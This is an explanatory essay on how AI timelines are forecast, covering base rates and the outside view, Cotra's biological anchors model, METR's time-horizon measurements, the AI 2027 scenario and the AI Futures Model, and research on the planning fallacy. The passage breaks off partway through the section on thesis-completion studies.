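# Base rates, analogies and detailed models in forecasting AI timelines

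## Two ways to estimate when AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one, rather than a single year. People ask most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

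Forecasters build probability distributions for AGI's arrival date in two main ways. Some look at how long comparable breakthroughs took and derive a probability from that record. Others look at AI itself, work out what still separates present systems from AGI, and estimate how long the remaining steps will take. The two methods can give quite different dates. People who put more trust in the historical record often cite the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that similar projects ran late. Psychologists identified both the fallacy and the distinction between the two methods from forecasts about much more ordinary projects, the best known being a school textbook.

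### The textbook project

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. He recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

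One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him to think of other teams that had started from scratch, and how much longer they had needed once they reached the stage his own team was at now. Fox recalled that about 40% of them never finished. Of those that did, he couldn't think of any that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman then asked how his team compared with the others in skill and resources. Fox said it was slightly below average.

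A few minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He had known the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with his own team. The team argued a little, carried on as before, and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two kinds of forecast made in that room. The two-year estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as a plan, a scenario or a model of the steps. The team projected forward from the number of chapters it meant to write and the time the first ones had taken. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class (here, teams that had tried to develop a curriculum from nothing),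 and the base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred among them.

An outside view is a starting point, and Kahneman allows for adjusting it. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center on his high-school basketball team, you will guess higher. In the same way, Fox's remark that the curriculum team was slightly below average made an already grim forecast slightly grimmer.

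Fox's range of "seven to ten years" leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished. If the other 60% finished at an even pace between year seven and year ten, the chance of having a book by year eight was only 20% (a third of 60%), and it didn't reach one half until about nine and a half years. Similarly, an AI forecaster may put some probability on AGI never arriving, or not arriving this century, and a median date that leaves this probability out means something different from one that includes it.

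The story is a good illustration of the outside view but weak evidence for it. Eight years fell within Fox's range, but Kahneman puts this down to luck and says it shouldn't count in favour of the outside view. Fox was one man remembering cases off the top of his head. Kahneman argues more modestly that if the reference class is sensible, its statistics will give a rough idea of what size of answer to expect, and will sometimes show that the forecast from the plan is far off.

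### What the forecaster knows

The two views rest on a distinction between singular and distributional information, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report that later writers usually cite by its 1979 publication. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, while distributional information is knowledge of how outcomes were spread across similar cases. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. For a doctor predicting how long a patient will live, the patient's age and medical history are singular, and population statistics are distributional.

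Most forecasters have some singular information, about the case itself, and some distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give the distribution too little weight. They attributed the planning fallacy to this habit, and later experimenters tested the fallacy on students and other people with deadlines. Detailed knowledge of a case can make the problem worse, because the better you know a project, the less it seems to resemble earlier ones. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) extended the point to business decisions, arguing that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and that overly optimistic forecasts come from anchoring on plans and scenarios.

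Distributional information, such as a base rate, is different from a prior probability in Bayesian statistics, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A prior is whatever you believed before seeing a given piece of evidence, and it may rest only on a hunch, whereas a base rate has to come from records of actual cases. So a person who says that AGI by 2035 is "unlikely on priors" may or may not have a base rate in mind.

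A passage in the 1977 report makes it harder to apply all this to AI. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that many prediction problems are essentially unique, because little or no relevant distributional information exists, and that experts must then rely on singular information alone. One of their two examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. Predicting when AGI will arrive looks much more like predicting that cure than predicting when a textbook will be finished. For both AGI and the cure, nobody knows in advance which research will work, and there are no earlier attempts that reached the same goal.

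The same report describes a partial remedy. When cases look too different to compare, the forecaster can compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two novel products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget compare quite well. Similarly, a forecaster with no data on England's share of the market in a new kind of urban transport can use its share across many advanced technologies. For AI, the forecaster can ask how long ambitious research goals have generally taken once people started serious work on them, instead of asking when AGI will arrive. There are data on that question, but it is harder to say whether they are relevant to AGI, and a large part of the disagreement over base rates for AI is about their relevance.

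### What has to arrive

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what will have happened by then. The definition of AGI above leaves several things open. "Virtually any" task might mean nine in ten or all but a handful, and "a human" might mean a typical adult or the best specialist in each field. The definition also doesn't specify cost, or whether a single laboratory demonstration is enough or the system has to be in ordinary use.

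These choices can move a forecast by decades even when people agree about how AI will progress. Suppose two people both expect AI to match a typical office worker in 2032 and the best specialist in every field in 2050. If asked when AGI will arrive, one may say 2032 and the other 2050 because they define AGI differently. The first would look like an optimist and the second like a sceptic, even though they expect the same progress.

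The definition of AGI also determines which past cases are comparable. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but flying took decades more to become an ordinary way to travel. For a reference class of inventions, the first date is the relevant one if AGI means a first working system, and the later date is if it means a change in how most people work. A forecaster who uses the dates of first demonstrations to predict economic transformation will get a date that is too early.

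### Four ways of reasoning

People who forecast AI reason in at least four ways that are worth distinguishing, more than the two terms "inside view" and "outside view" can separate. The textbook project can illustrate all of them.

Suppose someone on Kahneman's team had said that their cousin's group wrote a biology textbook in three years, so the team would need about three as well. This is an analogy, a comparison with one or a few past cases that are too few or too loosely similar to give a frequency. The cousin's book shows that it's possible to finish a textbook in three years, but not how often groups do.

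Fox did better than that because he had a reference class. He could remember quite a few teams, knew the details of several, and could estimate what share had failed. Forecasters call the general method reference class forecasting. It uses the record of how often or how fast similar cases reached an outcome to predict the new case or correct an existing estimate. Because the name carries some prestige, people also apply it to other methods. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo includes a correction from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that much of what people call reference class forecasting is really analogy, and that a proper reference class needs a larger sample and an especially close resemblance.

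Trend extrapolation continues a measured series into the future. In AI the series might be the computing power that goes into training, or the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For a quantity that grows by steady doubling, the waiting time is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{x^*}{x_0}\right)$$

where $x_0$ is the present value, $d$ is the doubling time and $x^*$ is the value that counts as arrival. Take some invented numbers. If the time horizon is 8 hours and doubles every six months, it reaches a working month (160 hours) in about 26 months. If arrival means a working year (2,000 hours), the wait is about 48 months. Researchers can measure $x_0$ and $d$. They can't measure $x^*$ in the same way, because someone has to argue that an AI able to do tasks of that length would amount to AGI, and that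 is an argument about what general intelligence consists of. So even a forecast that looks like pure curve-fitting usually has a theory somewhere inside it.

A causal model makes the theory explicit by listing what has to happen, showing how the parts depend on one another, and putting a number on each. For the textbook, such a model might have included chapters, trial lessons and ministry approvals. An advantage of this method is that the forecaster can update the model when there is news. If the ministry had cut the budget, a modeller could have changed that input and got a new date, while Fox's 40% would have stayed the same. The weakness is that the model allows no time for anything the modeller leaves out. Kahneman says his team was held up by divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies, none of which anyone would have put in a plan.

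Reference classes clearly belong to the outside view and causal models to the inside view, but trend extrapolation is harder to classify. The textbook team extrapolated from its own rate of writing, which Kahneman counts as the inside view. AI forecasters often treat trend extrapolation as part of the outside view.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

By 2021 Kokotajlo had noticed that he and the people around him were using "outside view" for many different things. He listed the uses he could remember from hundreds of conversations with dozens of people, and did the same for "inside view". The table gives both lists, with related items side by side.

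| What people call "outside view" | What people call "inside view" |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of how the thing works |
| Trend extrapolation | Trend extrapolation with an argument for why that trend is the right one |
| Deference to the many, such as expert surveys or markets | Deference to a trusted few |
| Priors, including ones that come from raw intuition | Intuition after imagining the case in detail |
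| Combining several methods with intuitive weights | Having any model at all |
| Shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Distrust of claims that sound weird | |
| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's timelines model |

The last row is unusual because Kokotajlo had heard people call the same model both an outside view and an inside view. In it, Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system and when somebody would be able to afford it. Kokotajlo could see why people used both labels, which had come to depend on what the speaker was comparing the model with. Cotra's model is full of detail about AI compared with a simple extrapolation of economic growth, but it looks like detached statistics next to taking the word of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

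He drew his lists from his own memory, so they aren't a survey of usage, and his figure of only about 20% for uses that involved a reference class is a guess. But his main complaint doesn't depend on the percentage. The studies that gave the outside view its good reputation were about reference classes. When critics say "outside view" and mean that a claim sounds like science fiction, they benefit from that reputation without using the method the studies tested. He gives the correction of biases as another example. A person thinks, "people in my circle are biased toward early dates, so I'll push mine later", and feels that this is the outside view. But the size of that adjustment comes from intuition, whereas Fox's correction came from a record, and the person hasn't looked for biases in the other direction.

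Kokotajlo also criticized a procedure he had slipped into using himself. The forecaster takes some outside-view methods, adds some inside-view methods if he feels expert enough, and averages the results with weights that feel right. People attributed this procedure to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. Kokotajlo, who had earlier written a long summary of the tournament research, says that Tetlock doesn't recommend the procedure and that the tournament results don't support it.

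The essay opens with a remark Kokotajlo had heard, that anyone trying to understand an AGI takeoff (the period in which AI quickly surpasses human ability) must use the outside view because no one has ever seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, since statistics of past takeoffs would be very useful but there are none.

He proposed permanently dropping both terms and naming the actual method instead. He said each method is appropriate in some situations, even distrust of weird claims. He wanted people to say things like "the best reference classes make AGI look far off" or "I don't think there are any good reference classes for AGI". Those two statements contradict each other in a useful way, because a listener can ask which classes the speaker has in mind.

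Alex_Altair, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded by *Taboo “Outside View”* and replied that the distinction had often helped him reach better beliefs. He pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which are still good concepts. He would have accepted a milder rule, under which speakers consider what they mean by "outside view" and listeners ask. Kokotajlo called this sensible but kept to the stronger rule, a ban on the term. One crux for him was whether the ban had made actual conversations better or worse, and the two had only scattered impressions of that.

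Another reviewer made what seems the better case for keeping the words. This reviewer argued that the items on the "outside" list mostly involve looking at patterns and the general shape of things, while those on the "inside" list involve thinking about mechanisms and causes. Tracking the difference, in the reviewer's view, helps you see what an argument is meant to do. The reviewer didn't think that either kind was better, or that calling an argument "outside" gave it scientific backing.

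This seems right, but Kokotajlo's main complaint still applies. Knowing whether an argument relies on patterns or on mechanisms tells us little about how far to trust it. Deferring to a survey and counting forty past projects both rely on patterns, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. The narrow meaning of "outside view" is safer when asking whether the planning fallacy favours base rates in AI forecasting, because the psychologists' findings were about reference classes.

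### Sorting some examples

Here are four invented statements of the kind people make about AI timelines.

*"Physicists went from discovering fission to testing a bomb in under seven years, so AGI could come just as suddenly."* This is an analogy based on one case, which the speaker picked knowing how it turned out. To use a reference class, the speaker would have to collect discoveries that looked as promising at the time, including those that produced nothing usable for decades, and count how many produced a working technology within seven years.

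*"Researchers reached ten of these fifty grand technical goals within forty years of starting, so I'd give AGI a 20% chance over its first forty years."* The fifty goals are the reference class, and 20% is the base rate. We can assess this forecast by asking how the goals were chosen and whether the same rule would have included AGI.

Someone who says "AI systems gain ten points a year on this exam, so they'll pass the best human score in 2029" is extrapolating a trend. The forecast doesn't use data on other technologies or a frequency, though it may well feel like an outside view because it rests on past data. It is also only a forecast about an exam until somebody argues that passing the exam amounts to AGI.

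*"On the outside view AGI is at least twenty years off, because it will have to learn continually from experience and nobody will crack that quickly."* This is a very small causal model, although the speaker calls it the outside view. The speaker names a missing capability and guesses how long it will take to build, without mentioning any past cases. Anyone who wants to dispute the twenty years should therefore ask about continual learning.

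## Forecasts built from a model of the steps

The speaker who predicted that AGI was twenty years away because of continual learning used a causal model with one part. Published timeline models can have dozens of parts, but forecasters build them in much the same way. They name a target, split it into requirements, estimate when each requirement will be met, and combine the estimates into a probability distribution over dates.

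A simple example is a model that forecasts when whole brain emulation will become feasible. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes it in a review of timeline forecasts. Whole brain emulation means simulating a human brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as the brain does. It requires enough computing hardware, a project with the money to pay for it, a sufficiently detailed brain scan, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working simulation. The modeller gave each requirement its own probability distribution over dates, based partly on historical data and partly on personal judgment. A computer then drew a random date for each requirement, kept the latest of the four, and repeated the process many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The median date was 2064, with a 25% chance that emulation would be feasible by 2050.

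Keeping the latest date makes sense because the simulation needs all four things. But the computer drew the four dates independently, and Epoch AI points out that better scanners would probably also speed up neuroscience. The way a modeller combines the estimates can shift a forecast by many years.

### How splitting a forecast can mislead

Suppose a project has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is

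$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The project will probably be late, even though no step looks worrying on its own.

Multiplying can also make success look less likely than it is, because steps usually aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the project is well run, which gives each step a 98% chance of being on time, and a 20% chance that it is badly run, which gives each step only a 58% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten are on time is now about 65%, nearly double the 35% for independent steps. If the first nine steps have gone well, the project is almost certainly well run, so the tenth will probably go well too. A forecaster who multiplies separate guesses for ten requirements for AGI, without asking how likely each is once the earlier ones have been met, can make AGI look very remote.

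Adding up the median durations of successive steps causes a different problem. The total tends to be too low, because research steps can overrun by much more than they can finish early. A step expected to take a year can save at most a year, but it can run three years over. A common way to represent this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. With a median of one year and a spread (sigma) of 1, a step has about a one-in-six chance of taking longer than 2.7 years, and its average duration is 1.65 years. Five such steps in sequence have a median total of about seven years, compared with the five years obtained by adding their medians.

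Both the ten-step project and the five-step one assume a single way to reach the goal. Suppose instead that there are three independent routes to AGI, any one of which would be enough, and that each has a constant yearly chance of success that gives it a median of 30 years. The chance that a particular route is still unfinished after $t$ years is $2^{-t/30}$, so the chance that all three are unfinished is

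$$\left(2^{-t/30}\right)^3 = 2^{-t/10}$$

The chance that none of the three routes has succeeded falls to one half after ten years. A forecaster who models only one route, however carefully, will therefore expect to wait 30 years instead of ten. But if all three depend on the same missing discovery, they aren't independent, and having three shortens the wait much less.

So a detailed model can give a date that is too early because the modeller left out steps or ignored long delays, or too late because the modeller left out possible routes to AI or treated related steps as independent. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

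### Biological anchors

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s was the one that people had called both an inside view and an outside view. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when somebody would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be enough. The question then became when the computation that people could afford would exceed the computation required:

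$$P(\text{transformative AI is trainable by year } Y) = P(\text{required}_Y \le \text{affordable}_Y)$$

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Cotra estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP each second, and added a factor of ten because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. A network of that size would need roughly $10^{13}$ training examples. The computation needed for each example depends on how long the AI has to act before it gets useful feedback, which Cotra called the effective horizon. Training would take around $10^{30}$ FLOP in total if feedback comes after one second, and a million times more if it comes after a million seconds, or about twelve days.

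She didn't know which horizon was right, or whether the size of the brain was the right comparison, so she spread her probability over six routes. The weight on each route is the probability that it needs the least computation of the routes that work.

| What sets the computation required | Rough FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{30}$ to $10^{33}$ | 20% |
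| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has information | Slightly above the shortest-feedback route | 10% |
| One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{24}$, before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | About $10^{41}$ | 10% |
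| None of these works | | 10% |

In estimating how much computation would be affordable, Cotra expected its price to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years.

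The median was 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. Cotra then considered what the model left out. Transformative AI could come later if computation is not the only bottleneck, or earlier if researchers find a cheaper way to build it. She guessed that these roughly cancelled and rounded the median to 2050. In 2022 she revised it to 2040, with a 10% chance by 2026. Epoch AI's review attributes the revision partly to greater confidence that scaling up deep learning would work, and partly to a less demanding idea of what counts as transformative AI.

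Most of the remaining gap between Cotra's original date and current forecasts seems to come from her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relays John Crox's comparison of the growth rates Cotra expected with those Epoch AI later measured. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective computation (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

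If AI in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude short of the requirement, constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would close the gap in about 22 years, in 2042, while 10.7-fold growth would close it in about 12 years, in 2032. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She had assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly.

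Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, had already objected that Cotra used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress. This made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

When Alexander calls the original conclusion "twenty years too late", he is comparing it with other forecasts, because AGI hasn't arrived. He helped write AI 2027, one of the forecasts with much earlier dates. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense also requires a change in the economy, which could come well after a system capable enough to count as AGI. She seems to have got the growth rate badly wrong, but nobody can yet say how many years off her forecast is.

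### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound. He didn't trust the anchors, because the amount of computation in a brain may be a poor guide to how much a quite different machine will need. He also expected researchers to discover an approach that couldn't be represented as a steady improvement in algorithms and would make the calculation irrelevant.

Yudkowsky's third complaint was about the method's history. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Yudkowsky also cited the writer Charles Platt's generalization that people always put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, was 2050, which was also thirty years off. Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2021 dialogue, which Alexander's earlier review of the report reproduces in part. In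 it he says that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another such estimate of thirty years, and that it will be just as uninformative.

Yudkowsky's dialogue also includes an invented reply from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. It answers that a valid method might point to 2050 whatever year somebody tried it, and that the report had tried to show that its own method would have given about the same date in earlier years. The thirty-year gap would then be a coincidence of when Cotra wrote. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the foundation, wrote a cautious defence of the report. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls the method the best available for making a best guess, but admits that it has much less history behind it than climate modelling. In the title of a follow-up for sceptical readers, he describes biological anchors as being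 about "bounding, not pinpointing" the date.

The historical complaint looks weaker now than it did in 2021. Ray Kurzweil, using a similar comparison with the brain, predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. These dates are close to many current forecasts, though that doesn't make them right. Alexander notes that no new approach has overturned the scaling trends so far.

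Yudkowsky had a better point about routes. He expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something else. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the three routes. Cotra's table included several routes, but she measured the difficulty of each in computation and allowed for anything else only by a rough adjustment at the end. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that the date would come earlier, although the reason so far has been faster progress along the existing route.

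### METR's time horizons

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate time horizons instead of comparing AI with brains. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's success rate to the time each task took people. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

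METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR has since lowered some of the recent values by up to a fifth, which hardly changes the trend.

A forecaster who wants a date from this series has to decide which tasks matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of only four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, a system that scores 10 hours on METR's tasks would manage 200 hours on the easily checked work and perhaps 4 hours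 on a company's ordinary work. That difference is more than five doublings, so at one doubling every four months the choice of tasks can move a forecast by nearly two years.

METR is also running out of tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Longer tasks are much more expensive to build, and METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on them. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less give up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether horizons were still doubling steadily or starting to grow much faster.

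He also pointed out two flaws in the measurements. The people who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, so an hour doesn't mean quite the same thing across the scale. And because of how METR fits the curve, a system can get strictly better at tasks of one length but end up with a lower overall horizon. Kokotajlo guessed that neither flaw matters much in practice, and he still called the trend the best single source of evidence.

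### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, and in April 2025 he and several co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledged in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detailed scenarios are less likely to be true than vague statements, but he thought it valuable to work through specific possibilities even when any particular one is unlikely. The scenario's overall pace matched Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

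The team published a timeline model alongside the scenario. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could match the output of an AI company with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length such a system would need. Another, called "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between the benchmark and real work. Real programmers work in huge codebases, for example, and often get no clear signal of whether they have succeeded.

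People working on the same model disagreed a good deal about the inputs. The forecasting company FutureSearch, a co-author of the timeline forecast, gave an estimate of the time until superhuman coders that was about three times as long as the other forecasters' estimates, partly because it thought AI companies might put commercial products ahead of the race to AGI.

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the time-horizon curve. In one setting each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so that growth was faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes $d$, then $N$ doublings take

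$$T_N = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^N)$$

However large $N$ gets, the total time never exceeds $10d$. With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite within five years. A thousandfold increase (ten doublings) takes 39 months and a millionfold increase takes 53. So if today's systems were a thousand times worse than they are, and a forecast therefore required a millionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one, its date would move by only 14 months, compared with five years under steady six-month doublings. titotal objected that a curve like this gives an early date almost regardless of where AI is now, that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that the team hadn't justified it well enough to present the results as research.

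The team discussed the criticism with titotal and acknowledged mistakes, but kept faster-than-exponential growth, mainly for a theoretical reason. At some point there will presumably be AI systems that outperform humans on tasks of every length, and their time horizon will be infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the curve has to steepen eventually. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether the steepening has started or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

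### The rebuilt model

At the end of 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which starts with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's trend to estimate how much effective computation such a system needs, then projects how quickly companies will reach that amount. The projection accounts for the supply of computing power, the number of human researchers, the computing power available for experiments, and how much AI is already speeding up AI research.

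The next stage after the automated coder is a superhuman AI researcher, which can automate all of AI research. This requires what the team calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. In the last stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. An explosion at that point depends on research taste improving faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste alone were enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of the simulations.

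With every input at its median, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the most comparable version of the old model. The team attributed about two of those years to AI having less effect on AI research before that point. The old model had implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the meantime. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added another year, the need for computing power to run experiments added one more, and updated inputs accounted for the rest. The team said these changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence about AI had. A forecaster who allowed only for uncertainty in the inputs would have missed most of that shift.

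Most of the allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work is now in one input, the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, or almost three and a half years at four months per doubling. Nobody has data that would settle which horizon is needed.

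METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the new model on much the same grounds as titotal criticized the old one. The new model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that controls whether doublings get easier can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. Kokotajlo had tried a similar change with his own inputs. Assuming steady exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, and also assuming the faster four-month doubling of recent years brought it forward to 2030.

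The AI Futures team says that many of the model's inputs are guesses, and it lets anyone change them on a website. It defends the model by arguing that people who forecast AGI have to weigh many considerations somehow, and that doing this explicitly is better than doing it in one's head. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it gives an outsider little reason to accept the resulting date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, lists independent validation of influential models among the things AGI forecasting still lacks.

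The forecasters also adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the old model and was glad he had. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

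### The medians in 2026

The team's forecasts became earlier again during 2026. The table shows some of its members' stated medians, which aren't all for the same milestone.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid 2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
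| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Readers can easily misread such a series by comparing one person's date for coding with another's date for a harder milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles had made substantial errors in reporting changes to their forecasts.

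The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported Kokotajlo's move to mid 2028 and a shift of similar size in Lifland's forecast. In August the project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence, after adding methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate that speedup than time horizons if there were good data on it.

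A much larger change came on 10 November, when the AI Futures Project published an update whose title says that the intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all". The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. That milestone comes after the automated coder in the model, so the change is bigger than it first appears from the table.

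The most important new evidence was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Benchmarks and other observations that year showed the kind of acceleration to which Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance.

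The estimate bears directly on the effect of AI on AI research, one of the model's most uncertain inputs, so there is good reason for it to move the forecast a lot. But the range is wide. With a 1.3-fold speedup, research that used to take a year would finish less than three months sooner, while with a threefold speedup it would finish eight months sooner. thezvi agreed that the dates should move earlier but still put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

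## The planning fallacy: what was measured and why it happens

Lifland moved his forecast later to account for things his model left out. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people's forecasts of their own work.

People commit the planning fallacy when they expect to finish a project on time even though they believe similar projects usually run late (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*). In the researchers' classroom survey, students reported that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

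People can run late without committing the fallacy. A first-time novelist may have no idea how long novels take, and a contractor may promise a date she doesn't believe. Someone who always names the date by which she has a 50% chance of finishing should miss it half the time. The 1957 estimates for the Sydney Opera House had it opening early in 1963 for \$7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for \$102 million. To call even this the planning fallacy, we would need to know what the planners believed about similar buildings and whether they believed their own estimate.

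### Theses and everyday tasks

In the first of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they expected to submit them. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. The averages exclude four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

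The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their own worst-case predictions. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate and some finished very late, but almost nobody finished much earlier than that estimate.

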